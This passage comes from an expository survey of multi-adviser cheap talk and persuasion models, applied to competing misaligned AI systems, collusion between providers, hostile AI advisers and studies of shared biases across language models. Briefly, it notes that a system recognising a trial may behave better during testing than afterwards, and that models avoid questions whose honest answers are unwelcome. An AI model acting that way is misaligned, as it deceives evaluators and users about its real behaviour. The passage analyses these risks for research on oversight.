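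For example, suppose the meeting still has to be within a kilometre of the station, and the first adviser has a bias of 100 metres to the east and the second a bias of 100 metres to the north. Both name places near the south-western edge, but the first adviser's is slightly further east and the second's is slightly further north. A nearby response that rewards neither would have to be no further east than the second adviser's place and no further north than the first's, which would put it outside the circle. The nearest response inside the circle that rewards neither is about 140 metres away, even if the two reports differ by only a metre.

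### When the biases are uncertain

In Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger's model, each adviser knows its own bias. The decision-maker knows only the range of directions in which each adviser's bias could point, called its bias cone, and the bias can be any size.

To deter a lie, the decision-maker needs to respond with an action that is no better for the adviser than telling the truth, whichever bias in the cone the adviser has. These actions form the adviser's punishment region. An action a is in the region for a true state θ if b · a ≤ b · θ for every bias b in the cone, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The move from θ to a must therefore not go forwards along any possible bias. Only the direction of the move matters, because distance alone doesn't deter an adviser whose bias might be very large.

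In two dimensions, each adviser's punishment region is a wedge. It is 180 degrees wide if the decision-maker knows the direction of the adviser's bias exactly, and one degree narrower for each degree of uncertainty about that direction. Full revelation is possible if, for every pair of conflicting reports, at least one feasible action lies in both advisers' punishment regions.

Suppose the decision-maker knows only that neither adviser has a negative bias on any dimension. If one reports (0.7, 0.4) and the other reports (0.6, 0.5), the decision-maker can take the lower number on each dimension and choose (0.6, 0.4). The lying adviser has then lowered only the first coordinate if the truth was (0.7, 0.4), or only the second if it was (0.6, 0.5). Either change makes an adviser who wants more on both dimensions worse off. With a bias of (2, 1), for instance, the adviser's squared loss rises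 from 5 to 5.41 in the first case and to 5.21 in the second.

Meyer and colleagues call this the min rule. For other cones in two dimensions, the decision-maker takes the two outermost possible directions of bias and, along each, uses the report that lies less far. The rule extends the one-dimensional policy of believing the lower of two reports when both advisers want a higher action. The decision-maker doesn't need to know which adviser sent which report to apply it.

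A parent using the video app could apply the min rule without measuring either adviser's bias. If both advisers might favour too much engagement and too little privacy, but never the opposite, the parent can take the lower engagement figure and the higher privacy figure. But the parent needs to know which way the advisers might be biased on every setting. If an adviser might want either more or less accuracy than is best, any response that changes the accuracy setting could reward that adviser.

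### Testing the edge of the feasible set

The min rule works only if it always leads to a feasible action. Meyer and colleagues give a geometric test for this, called the local deterrence condition. The test uses arrows that start at each point on the edge of the feasible set, except the corners, and point inwards at right angles to the edge. When the decision-maker knows the directions of both biases but not their sizes, full revelation in two dimensions is possible if and only if none of these arrows points strictly between the two biases.

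If an arrow points between the two biases, every small step that stays inside the feasible set moves forwards along at least one of them, so at least one adviser would welcome it. If no arrow does, some feasible step is bad for both advisers. Because the set is convex, if small lies can be deterred everywhere along the edge, large ones can be too.

The arrows around a disc point in every direction, so some always fall between two different biases. A square has only four arrows, one for each side, and none falls between two biases in the same quadrant.

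The condition also implies that whether a single limit prevents full revelation depends on what the advisers want. Suppose a government funds two programmes, with a cap on total spending and no other limits. If both advisers want more spending on each programme, the cap doesn't matter, because the government can punish contradictory reports by spending less. If both want less, the government would have to punish them by spending more, which the cap may rule out. For example, with biases of (−2, −1) and (−1, −3), the inward arrow at the cap, (−1, −1), lies between the two, so full revelation fails when the biases can be of any size.

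If the directions are uncertain too, the decision-maker in two dimensions can apply the same test to the two least aligned directions that either adviser might have. With three or more dimensions, checking the extreme directions in pairs isn't enough. In one of Meyer and colleagues' examples, the feasible set is a pyramid with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Full revelation is possible for any two advisers if the decision-maker knows that each wants more on one particular dimension only. But if each bias could be any mixture of increases, and one adviser reported (1, 0, 0) while the other reported (0, 1, 0), the decision-maker would need a response with no coordinate above zero, and the pyramid contains no such point.

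### Why the two results on robustness agree

Meyer and colleagues prove that whenever full revelation is possible in their model, it is also possible in a robust equilibrium, as long as the possible biases lie between a finite number of extreme directions. At first this seems to contradict Ambrus and Takahashi's finding that robust full revelation is impossible on smooth sets unless the biases point the same way.

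The two results rest on different assumptions about the sizes of the biases. When the feasible set is a disc, a decision-maker who knows that the biases are small can deter lies with distant punishments, so full revelation is possible but not robust. Meyer and colleagues allow arbitrarily large biases, which makes those punishments useless. Full revelation in a disc is then impossible if the biases point in two different directions, so their theorem does not cover that case. It applies where the feasible set has a corner in the right place or is unlimited in the right direction.

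When a safe response exists in the model and the feasible set is convex, the set also contains a safe response near the two reports. Convexity puts the whole triangle between the reports and the original safe response in the set. As the reports move closer together, some points in the triangle that punish both advisers also move closer to the reports.

In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer and colleagues showed that in two dimensions, robust full revelation is possible for biases of a known size exactly when full revelation is possible for biases of any size. So when revelation must be robust, the size of the conflict again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how the directions of the biases fit the shape of the feasible set.

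This kind of robustness is still fairly weak. Meyer and colleagues' advisers observe the state perfectly, and everyone believes that they do. If the decision-maker expected occasional mistakes, it would probably respond to reports of (0.7, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5) by choosing a point between them, and advisers could then gain by exaggerating, as in one dimension. The min rule is also as vulnerable to collusion as its one-dimensional counterpart. According to the same earlier version of the paper, no other fully revealing equilibrium in two dimensions is less vulnerable if the biases can be arbitrarily large.

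### Noisy advisers and nearly parallel biases

Noise distorts the chosen action even when the options are unlimited and the decision-maker knows both biases. In Battaglini's construction, any error in a report carries over directly into the action, and nearly parallel biases amplify it.

Adviser 1's report moves the action at right angles to adviser 1's bias, and it alone determines how far the action lies along adviser 2's bias. If the angle φ between the two biases is 90 degrees, the report moves the action straight along adviser 2's bias. At smaller angles, only a fraction sin φ of the movement is along that bias. The action therefore has to move 1/sin φ units in total to shift one unit along adviser 2's bias. If adviser 1 misjudges the state's position along that bias by one unit, the action is off by 1/sin φ units.

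| Angle between the biases | Error in the action for each unit of observation error |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.4 |
| 30° | 2 |
| 10° | 5.8 |
| 5° | 11.5 |
| 1° | 57 |

At 5 degrees, an adviser who misjudges the best meeting place by 100 metres can therefore move the meeting by more than a kilometre. Suppose the advisers' errors are independent, equally large in all directions, and typically one tenth as large as the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Taking the reports at face value is then worse than ignoring both advisers when the angle is below about 6 degrees.

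A sensible decision-maker would shade noisy reports towards what it expected beforehand, which changes the advisers' incentives. Suppose the biases are 60 degrees apart, the facts and the errors are normally distributed, and the errors are 0.3 times as large as the usual variation in the facts. If the decision-maker responds as well as it can to truthful reports, raising adviser 1's report by 1 moves the action about 0.05 along adviser 1's own bias. An adviser with a bias of 10 would then exaggerate by about 0.5 on average. The size of the bias matters again because the report no longer moves the action exactly at right angles to that bias. This problem doesn't arise if the two advisers' biases are at right angles to each other.

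In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, Battaglini (2004) describes a trade-off between getting the truth from each expert and combining many experts' observations to reduce the noise, so full revelation is never possible when the experts' information is noisy. But he also finds an equilibrium in which the outcome approaches the best possible one as the experts' observations become more precise. The outcome also approaches the best possible one as the number of experts grows, even if each expert's information is poor and all have significant, similar biases. Ambrus and Lu point out in a 2013 draft that his multidimensional result assumes an unlimited range of states and a decision-maker with no prior idea of which states are more likely.

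### Splitting the message between advisers

*Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2014) shows that two advisers who observe the state with a little noise can still come close to fully revealing it if the range of states is large compared with their biases. This works even in one dimension, because the advisers can split the message artificially.

Suppose the state is between 0 and 100, and divide this range into 100 one-unit cells. Every cell has a two-digit code. One adviser reports the first digit and the other reports the second. The codes are arranged so that cells with a digit in common are at least nine units apart. Changing one digit therefore moves the action so far from the true state that an adviser with a bias of 4 or less gains nothing by doing it. The decision-maker learns the state to within half a unit. On the same range, a single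 adviser with a bias of 4 could distinguish at most four intervals.

Every combination of digits describes a possible cell, so the decision-maker never has to interpret contradictory reports. The code also works if each adviser has a small chance of observing an unrelated state, because each can still be nearly certain that the other has seen the same cell.

Small errors that occur all the time are more damaging. An adviser who observes a state near the boundary between two cells can't tell which cell the other adviser has seen, and mismatched digits may produce an action far from both. Each adviser then has a reason to shift its boundary, the other shifts in response, and the code can break down. The 2013 draft avoids this in some cases by adding an impartial mediator or a second round of messages. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires one-dimensional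 equilibria to survive a broader class of small errors. Under that requirement, communication stays a fixed distance from full revelation, however large the range of states. The remaining equilibria divide the states into intervals, much like those of a single adviser. If the state is uniformly distributed and losses are squared, a second adviser with an equal or larger bias in the same direction adds nothing. When the range is large, the best pair is the least biased adviser in each direction.

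Adding advisers doesn't always solve the problem. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of advisers grows, even when biases are large. The equilibrium also survives rare observations of an unrelated state. But Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, finds the opposite in a model where many shareholders with noisy information cast advisory votes on a proposal and a manager makes the decision. If the conflict is moderate, all communication can break down once there are enough shareholders, even if there is only a tiny chance that the manager would want a proposal that shareholders would reject. A vote matters only when it tips the manager's decision. If many votes were informative, the fact that one vote could tip the decision would be strong evidence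 that the proposal is bad for shareholders, so each shareholder would ignore their own information and vote no.

A second opinion can be harmful when the advisers' motives are uncertain. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) models two partially informed experts, each of whom may be moderately or extremely biased and is the only one who knows which. A decision-maker who is worried enough about following an extremely biased expert may do better to consult one expert than two.

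## The view that competition between misaligned AI systems serves the user

The arrangements described so far require the decision-maker to know something about the direction of each adviser's bias. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that users of AI systems may not need to know this. In their model, several companies offer misaligned systems and compete to influence the user's decisions. If the companies' goals balance out in a particular way, a user who knows how each system behaves does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned system, even without knowing what any company wants.

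### The game and the convex hull condition

The party with goals in this model is the provider, the company that trains and releases a system. A provider cares about what the user does and about the facts. It gains nothing merely because the user consults its system. The game has three stages:

1. Every provider fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its system replies at each point in a conversation, given what the system knows.
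2. The user observes all the rules and decides how to question the systems.
3. Chance determines the facts, the user talks to each system separately, and then the user acts.

Fixing a communication rule in advance represents training a model and releasing it. Economists study this kind of communication as "Bayesian persuasion". In cheap talk, an adviser instead chooses its message after learning the facts.

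The convex hull condition says that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to the user's own. Write u for the user's utility and U₁ to U_k for the providers'. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state θ

|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + w_kU_k(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε.

The number ε is the largest error in the approximation. No single provider's goals have to resemble the user's.

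In Collina and colleagues' main example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug. Suppose there are two drugs, and drug A is right for 60 per cent of patients and drug B for the rest. The doctor and both companies gain 1 when a patient gets the right drug, and each company gains another 3 when the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of the companies' utilities is then the doctor's utility plus 1.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the condition holds exactly.

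| | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems say nothing, so the doctor always prescribes A | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| At least one system reveals the right drug | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Company A would like both systems to say nothing, but company B gains 1.6 by releasing an honest system, and one honest system is enough to inform the user.

### Why the user loses at most 2ε

The general proof works the same way. Let V be the utility the user would get from a perfectly aligned system, and suppose that such a system could teach the user which action is best. Take any equilibrium among the providers.

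1. Any provider could switch to the rule that an aligned system would use. The user would notice, learn the best action and take it, whichever provider had switched. Since no provider gains by switching in equilibrium, each one's utility is at least as high as it would be if the user knew the best action.
2. Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight and add them up. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium as it would be if the user knew the best action.
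3. By the convex hull condition, this average equals the user's utility up to a constant and an error of at most ε. Substituting the user's utility on both sides costs at most ε each time, and the constant cancels. The user's utility in equilibrium is therefore at least V − 2ε.

In the example, the companies' utilities always add up to 3 plus twice the doctor's. If the doctor gets less than 1, the sum is less than 5, so at least one company gets less than the 2.8 or 2.2 it would get if the doctor knew the right drug. That company would gain by releasing an honest system.

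An honest equilibrium exists even without the condition, because if two systems reveal everything, neither provider can change what the user learns by acting alone. The condition matters because it rules out bad equilibria.

An appendix shows that consulting systems with opposing goals isn't enough if their providers ignore each other. In its example, a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoffs as the judge if the defendant is convicted and nothing otherwise, while the defence lawyer gets them only if the defendant is acquitted, so the lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, so without any information the judge would convict.

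Suppose each lawyer picks the reporting rule that would work best for them if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor then says nothing, and the defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A judge who hears "innocent" thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, and acquits because in this example an indifferent judge does so. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, no more than from convicting everyone without listening, while full information would give 2. A prosecutor who took the defence's rule into account would reveal the truth, because that would raise the prosecutor's average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

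### Less capable users, and users who pick one system

The theorem assumes a user who questions several systems optimally and always draws the right conclusions. Collina and colleagues also study a simpler user, who honestly tells each system at every round how good each action looks so far. At the end, this user chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to λ times its expected utility. A higher λ makes the best action more likely, and with |A| actions the randomness lowers the user's expected utility by at most ln|A|/λ.

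This user still does nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium if the conversation is long enough and the user's information and the systems' are substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. But with only two actions and a utility scale from 0 to 1, the theorem requires 60 trillion rounds to guarantee that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 90 per cent reliability. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem offers no practical assurance about them.

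The result is stronger for a user who tries all the systems and then uses only the one that works best, as an employer might before signing a contract. This user still gets at least V − 2ε, even if an aligned system couldn't teach them the best action exactly. The user would choose a provider that offered the aligned rule, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider offered it. In this version, providers still care about the user's decisions when the user has chosen a rival.

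### Looking for the balance in data

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, the user was represented by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 1,000 scenarios from 0 to 100 under a prompt to judge like an ordinary person with common sense. GPT-4.1 then reworded this prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini's scores under the new prompts represented 100 imperfectly aligned systems. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, each film's average human rating represented the user, and 100 rewordings of a prompt about film tastes represented the systems.

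The researchers fitted weights to four fifths of the items and measured the error on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. They compared the best weighted combination of all 100 systems with the best single system.

| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean squared error, any non-negative weights | 52% | 75% |
| Reduction in mean squared error, weights adding up to 1 | 52% | 71% |
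| Systems used, on average, with any non-negative weights | 18 | 26 |

A simple average of the systems did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single system. The weighted combinations also did better in a second version, which started from six distinct characters. These included a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, and fans of different genres for MovieLens.

The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains people's answers to Pew Research surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched these people better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the combination included more models.

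These results support a weaker claim than the theorem needs. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the experiments measured average squared errors. A 52 per cent reduction in mean squared error still leaves the typical error at about 70 per cent of its former size. In the ETHICS test, GPT-4.1-mini also played both the user and the systems, so any bias of its own would affect both sides and wouldn't show up as misalignment. The other two tests avoid this problem by using people's opinions.

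Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one system. They used small tables of utilities, some invented and one based on MovieLens, with up to six providers. The user had no private information, and each system sent a single message. Each provider started with the rule that would suit it best if it had no rivals. The providers then took turns offering new rules that would attract the user and improve their own payoffs, until none could do so. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

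The user never did worse than the theorem's bound and in most cases did better, though in a few cases the worst equilibrium matched the bound exactly. Moving from one provider to two often improved the user's outcome a lot. For about a quarter of the provider groups in the MovieLens table, the process of competing offers ended in a better equilibrium than the worst one.

### How the condition differs from Battaglini's

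Collina and colleagues don't relate their condition to bias vectors, but with squared losses we can derive the connection in a few lines. A provider with bias vector b_i has the utility

−|a − θ − b_i|² = −|a − θ|² + 2b_i · (a − θ) − |b_i|².

The first term on the right is the user's own utility, and the last is a constant. When we take a weighted average over the providers, the middle term becomes 2(w₁b₁ + … + w_kb_k) · (a − θ). It vanishes for every action and state only if the weighted average of the bias vectors is zero. With squared losses and equal weights on all dimensions, the exact convex hull condition requires this average to be zero.

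Two biased advisers can meet the convex hull condition only if their biases point in exactly opposite directions. Battaglini's construction fails in that case because it needs biases that aren't parallel. It works for the parent's two advisers on the video app, one biased on engagement and privacy and the other on accuracy, but they violate the convex hull condition. With three advisers, both conditions can hold. For example, Battaglini's construction works for the biases (2, 1) and (1, −1), and adding an adviser with a bias of (−3, 0) brings the average bias to zero.

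The condition fails exactly when every adviser would welcome the same change in the action. With biases (2, 1) and (1, −1), for example, both advisers would welcome a small increase in the first coordinate. Each extra dimension adds directions in which all the advisers might agree against the user, so the user needs more advisers.

If the biases point in random directions, a theorem that Wendel published in 1962 gives the chance that they balance. It applies if each bias is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) extends it to other distributions. With n advisers and d dimensions, the chance under Wendel's theorem equals the chance of getting at least d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It reaches one half when there are 2d advisers. These are the figures for ten dimensions:

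| Advisers | Chance that some weighted average of their biases is zero |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 |
| 11 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 30 | 97% |

Battaglini's method needs only two advisers in any number of dimensions, but the decision-maker has to know the direction of each one's bias. Meeting the convex hull condition usually requires many more advisers, but the user doesn't have to know their biases or the weights that balance them. If the advisers also care about the dimensions in different proportions, those differences have to balance out too, which makes the condition harder to meet.

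With squared losses, commitment can also produce full disclosure without competition. Suppose a single provider with bias b fixes its rule in advance and the user knows the rule. A user who draws correct inferences is right on average, so the middle term in the formula above averages to zero. The provider's average loss is then the user's average squared error plus |b|². The provider can't reduce |b|², so it does best by revealing everything. In the one-dimensional game with a bias of 0.12, commitment would reduce the user's average squared error to zero, from 0.035 in the best cheap talk equilibrium.

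Competition matters more for providers like the drug companies because information can change how often the doctor prescribes drug A, whereas information can't change the average action in the game with squared losses.

The convex hull condition isn't always necessary even for such providers. Suppose the drug companies cared only about their own sales. No average of their utilities would then resemble the doctor's, but their interests would be directly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that when advisers are opposed in this way and the decision-maker chooses from a finite list of actions, every equilibrium reveals enough to identify the best action, except in unusual cases. The advisers in the paper's model also fix their rules in advance, and each can choose from a wide range of ways to gather and reveal evidence. If that range is very limited,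 adding an opposed adviser can reduce the information the decision-maker gets.

### Can a language model commit?

The proof of Collina and colleagues' theorem relies on the user noticing when a provider switches to a better rule. In a cheap talk game, the user can't see such a switch, so babbling remains an equilibrium however many advisers there are and however well their biases balance. A guarantee that covers every equilibrium therefore can't hold without commitment.

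Collina and colleagues base their assumption that a language model can commit to a rule in advance on how companies build these models. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and changing them takes time and money. Users know which product they are using and can learn how it behaves from their own experience and other people's. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer the cheap talk model because they think a language model can't make such a commitment.

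Fixed weights make a system's behaviour more stable than a human adviser's, but this helps only if the user can find out what rule the system follows. Someone who asks a system for weather forecasts can check them against the weather and will soon notice a slant. A patient who asks whether an operation is necessary may never learn whether the answer was right. The commitment model therefore fits questions that come up repeatedly and have answers users can later check. For other questions, the cheap talk model is closer to the user's situation.

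Commitment can also fail after a trial. A provider can change a system's instructions without retraining it, and a system that recognises a trial might behave better during the trial than afterwards. Collina and colleagues accept that models that don't assume commitment may become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

Models with penalties for lying fall between commitment and cheap talk. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study news sources that can misreport a fact but face a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The audience chooses between two actions. One source favours the first action, and Sanesi and Vaccari ask whether the audience gains from a second source that favours the other.

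A second source can expose the first one's exaggerations, but it can also add its own. The one-source and two-source markets both have many equilibria, so Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to select one in each. Under that rule, the audience gains from competition if the second source faces a high enough cost of lying. As this cost rises, the second source's distortions disappear, but it continues to restrain the first. The audience also gains if the two sources are mirror images.

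Without this way of selecting equilibria, a sufficiently sceptical audience can do better with one source than with two. Decisions that are better for the audience can also reduce total welfare, because a misleading source may gain more from the action it induces than the audience loses.

### One system for many users

Collina and colleagues' first paper assumes a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same five authors, allows users to differ. If providers can give each user a different conversation rule, a version of the guarantee holds for every user separately. Only some of the providers have to meet the balancing condition, and adding a user with unusual preferences doesn't weaken anyone else's guarantee.

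If each provider must offer everyone the same system, competition can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, two users each either guess a number or opt out. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, opting out is worth 0.1, and there are 20 equally likely numbers, so a blind guess is worth only 0.05. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 opts out. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

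If both systems reveal no information, both users opt out and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that released an informative system would inform both users and get only 1/3, so revealing nothing is an equilibrium. With personalised systems, provider 1 gains by telling user 1 the number and provider 2 gains by telling user 2, so both users learn it.

If a provider can reveal everything it knows, a stricter condition restores the guarantee for shared systems. Each relevant provider's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights. The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, and found errors about 40 per cent larger for the stricter one. Adding a new user can also break this guarantee for everybody else.

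### Collusion and shared bias

The theorem considers only what a provider can gain by acting alone, so it does not rule out collusion. The convex hull condition gives some protection. If the condition holds exactly and the user does worse than with an aligned system, the weighted average of the providers' utilities is lower too. At least one provider with a positive weight is then worse off than if the user knew the best action, so it has no reason to collude. Battaglini's construction lacks this protection, because both advisers can gain from a joint lie if they can enforce it.

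Payments between providers can remove the protection. In the drug example, if both systems say nothing, company A gains 0.8 and company B loses 1.6, so A's gain is too small to compensate B for staying silent. If A earns 9 from each sale instead of 3, the convex hull condition still holds exactly, with weights of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. But A now gains 3.2 from silence, so it can pay B 2 and leave both companies better off. The doctor then goes back to prescribing drug A to everyone. Observable rules even help the companies here, because A can easily check that B's system stays silent.

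A bias that all providers share is a problem even without collusion. If the judge hears two prosecutors instead of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither has any reason to reveal anything, and the judge convicts everyone. Adding a single defence lawyer solves this problem, however many prosecutors there are, because the condition allows a weight of zero on all the prosecutors but one. The user therefore needs at least one provider that opposes the shared bias, but not equal numbers on each side.

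The drug companies also share a bias, since they would all rather sell something than nothing. If the doctor can decide not to prescribe, and each of n companies gains 3 from selling its own drug, the equal-weight average of their utilities contains an extra 3/n whenever the doctor prescribes anything. The smallest possible ε for that average is then 1.5/n, and the guaranteed utility falls by 3/n. The guarantee is therefore worthless with two companies, but with 30 the doctor loses at most 0.1.

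Adding systems helps less if nearly all of them lean the same way. Suppose only one in 100 systems would prefer less engagement than is best for the user. The user would need 69 randomly chosen systems for an even chance of including one, and without one the biases can't balance. *Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022) relates the required number of random draws to Tukey depth, which here is the smallest share of biases on one side of any plane through zero.

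Collina and colleagues also suggest that balance could arise because developers all aim for the user's utility and miss it in random ways. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of systems meets the condition with equal weights. With 10 actions and 100 states, their formula shows that 530 systems are enough to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, and about 2,120 are enough for an ε of 0.05. If the developers' methods or data bias all the systems in the same direction, adding more systems doesn't remove that shared error.

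A user who has only one AI system, or who can't rule out that several share a bias, can limit how much influence AI advice has. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who decides which patients to treat with help from an AI that may be perfectly aligned or entirely hostile. The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated unnecessarily. The AI can lie about which patients need treatment, but the share it reports as needing treatment has to match the overall rate, which the designer already knows.

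Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI an attribute that splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.4. In the same case, a hostile AI could report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known rate of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the 60 per cent who don't need it and gets −0.6, whereas ignoring the AI and treating nobody would give 0.

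The designer can choose how far to trust the AI by giving it only attributes that single out small groups. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, a hostile AI can cause unnecessary treatment for at most that 1 per cent, but an aligned AI can't help many more patients than that either. Fudenberg and Liang show that when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the best and worst cases trade off at a constant rate, here one for one. When the share is closer to half, the trade-off is worse because a hostile AI has more ways to lie without contradicting the known share.

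## Whether AI systems' biases differ, and whether they can be known

Battaglini's construction requires advisers whose biases point in different, known directions, and the convex hull condition requires biases that balance out. Several recent studies bear on whether AI systems meet these requirements, though few were written with cheap talk in mind.

A study of models' preferences is better evidence of their biases than a study of their mistakes. A model that puts efficiency ahead of caution, or one brand ahead of another, pulls decisions in a particular direction. Getting a date wrong doesn't reflect a preference about the user's decision, so two models that make the same error needn't have similar biases.

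### Different developers, different priorities

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

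For many values, the disagreements were mainly between models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. A model's developer was a poor predictor of how often it expressed business effectiveness, although some models did so 4.5 times as often as others.

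These are differences in preferences, which Battaglini's construction requires. But the design can't show how much the models have in common. Zhang and colleagues compared priorities only on the requests that divided the models most, and they counted the values that set each model apart from the rest, so a preference shared by all twelve would not appear in the count.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also found wide differences when it gave six models 100 requests involving conflicts of values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 complied fully with only 35, mainly because it asked a clarifying question on 60. The models therefore differ in how readily they answer, but they may or may not differ in what they would recommend.

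### What the models have in common

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then made them start on the one they had chosen. The models ranked types of question in much the same order, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. For tasks from different industries, the correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had unrelated or slightly opposite preferences.

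One of the shared preferences is close to a bias in advice, although preferring some tasks to others isn't itself such a bias. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by an average of 310 points on a chess-style scale, enough that a model would choose an otherwise similar question about six times in seven.

The models in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) were also alike. Ten models from nine providers chose between acts involving care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Every model gave sanctity its lowest average score, and eight gave authority their highest. If we split each model's score for each value into the ten-model average and the model's difference from that average, the averages account for about 87 per cent of the squared deviations from a neutral score of 1,000, and the differences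 between models account for the other 13 per cent.

When language models recommend products, they show some biases that are shared across developers and others that are specific to one developer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models tended to say Nike when asked to name a running shoe and Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 categories, the brand they recommended most often differed from the one they named most often, and every major developer's models made similar switches. But when asked which AI assistant to use, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 per cent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 per cent. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

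Parikh traced the shared brand preferences to a stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better. In three openly documented training pipelines, that stage raised the share of the typical recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training data contained almost no comparisons of brands. Other language models had supplied or rated many of the preferred answers, and Parikh suspects that these judges' own preferences carried over. In the one pipeline with a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, training moved the model's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. If developers keep using each other's models as judges, their models may end up with similar biases without any agreement between the companies.

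A shared preference is a bias only if it differs from what the user would want, and Brooks shoes may well be better. Studies that compare models with humans have conflicting results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored models on a psychologist's list of basic values, such as power, tradition and concern for everyone's welfare, and found that most models clustered around one idealised profile. Closed models deviated from the human baseline by 87 per cent on average and open ones by 43 per cent. By contrast, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred models' priorities from their choices in 50 clinical dilemmas where either recommendation was medically reasonable, and found that the models differed substantially from one another. Most fell within the range of a panel of American physicians.

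### Models also make the same mistakes

The evidence on mistakes is more uniform. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, a pair gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked their wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies, so better models may provide less variety.

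Later studies found the same in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 per cent. Yet for 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities, and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. If errors are about equally large and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, averaging n models multiplies the mean squared error by

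ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

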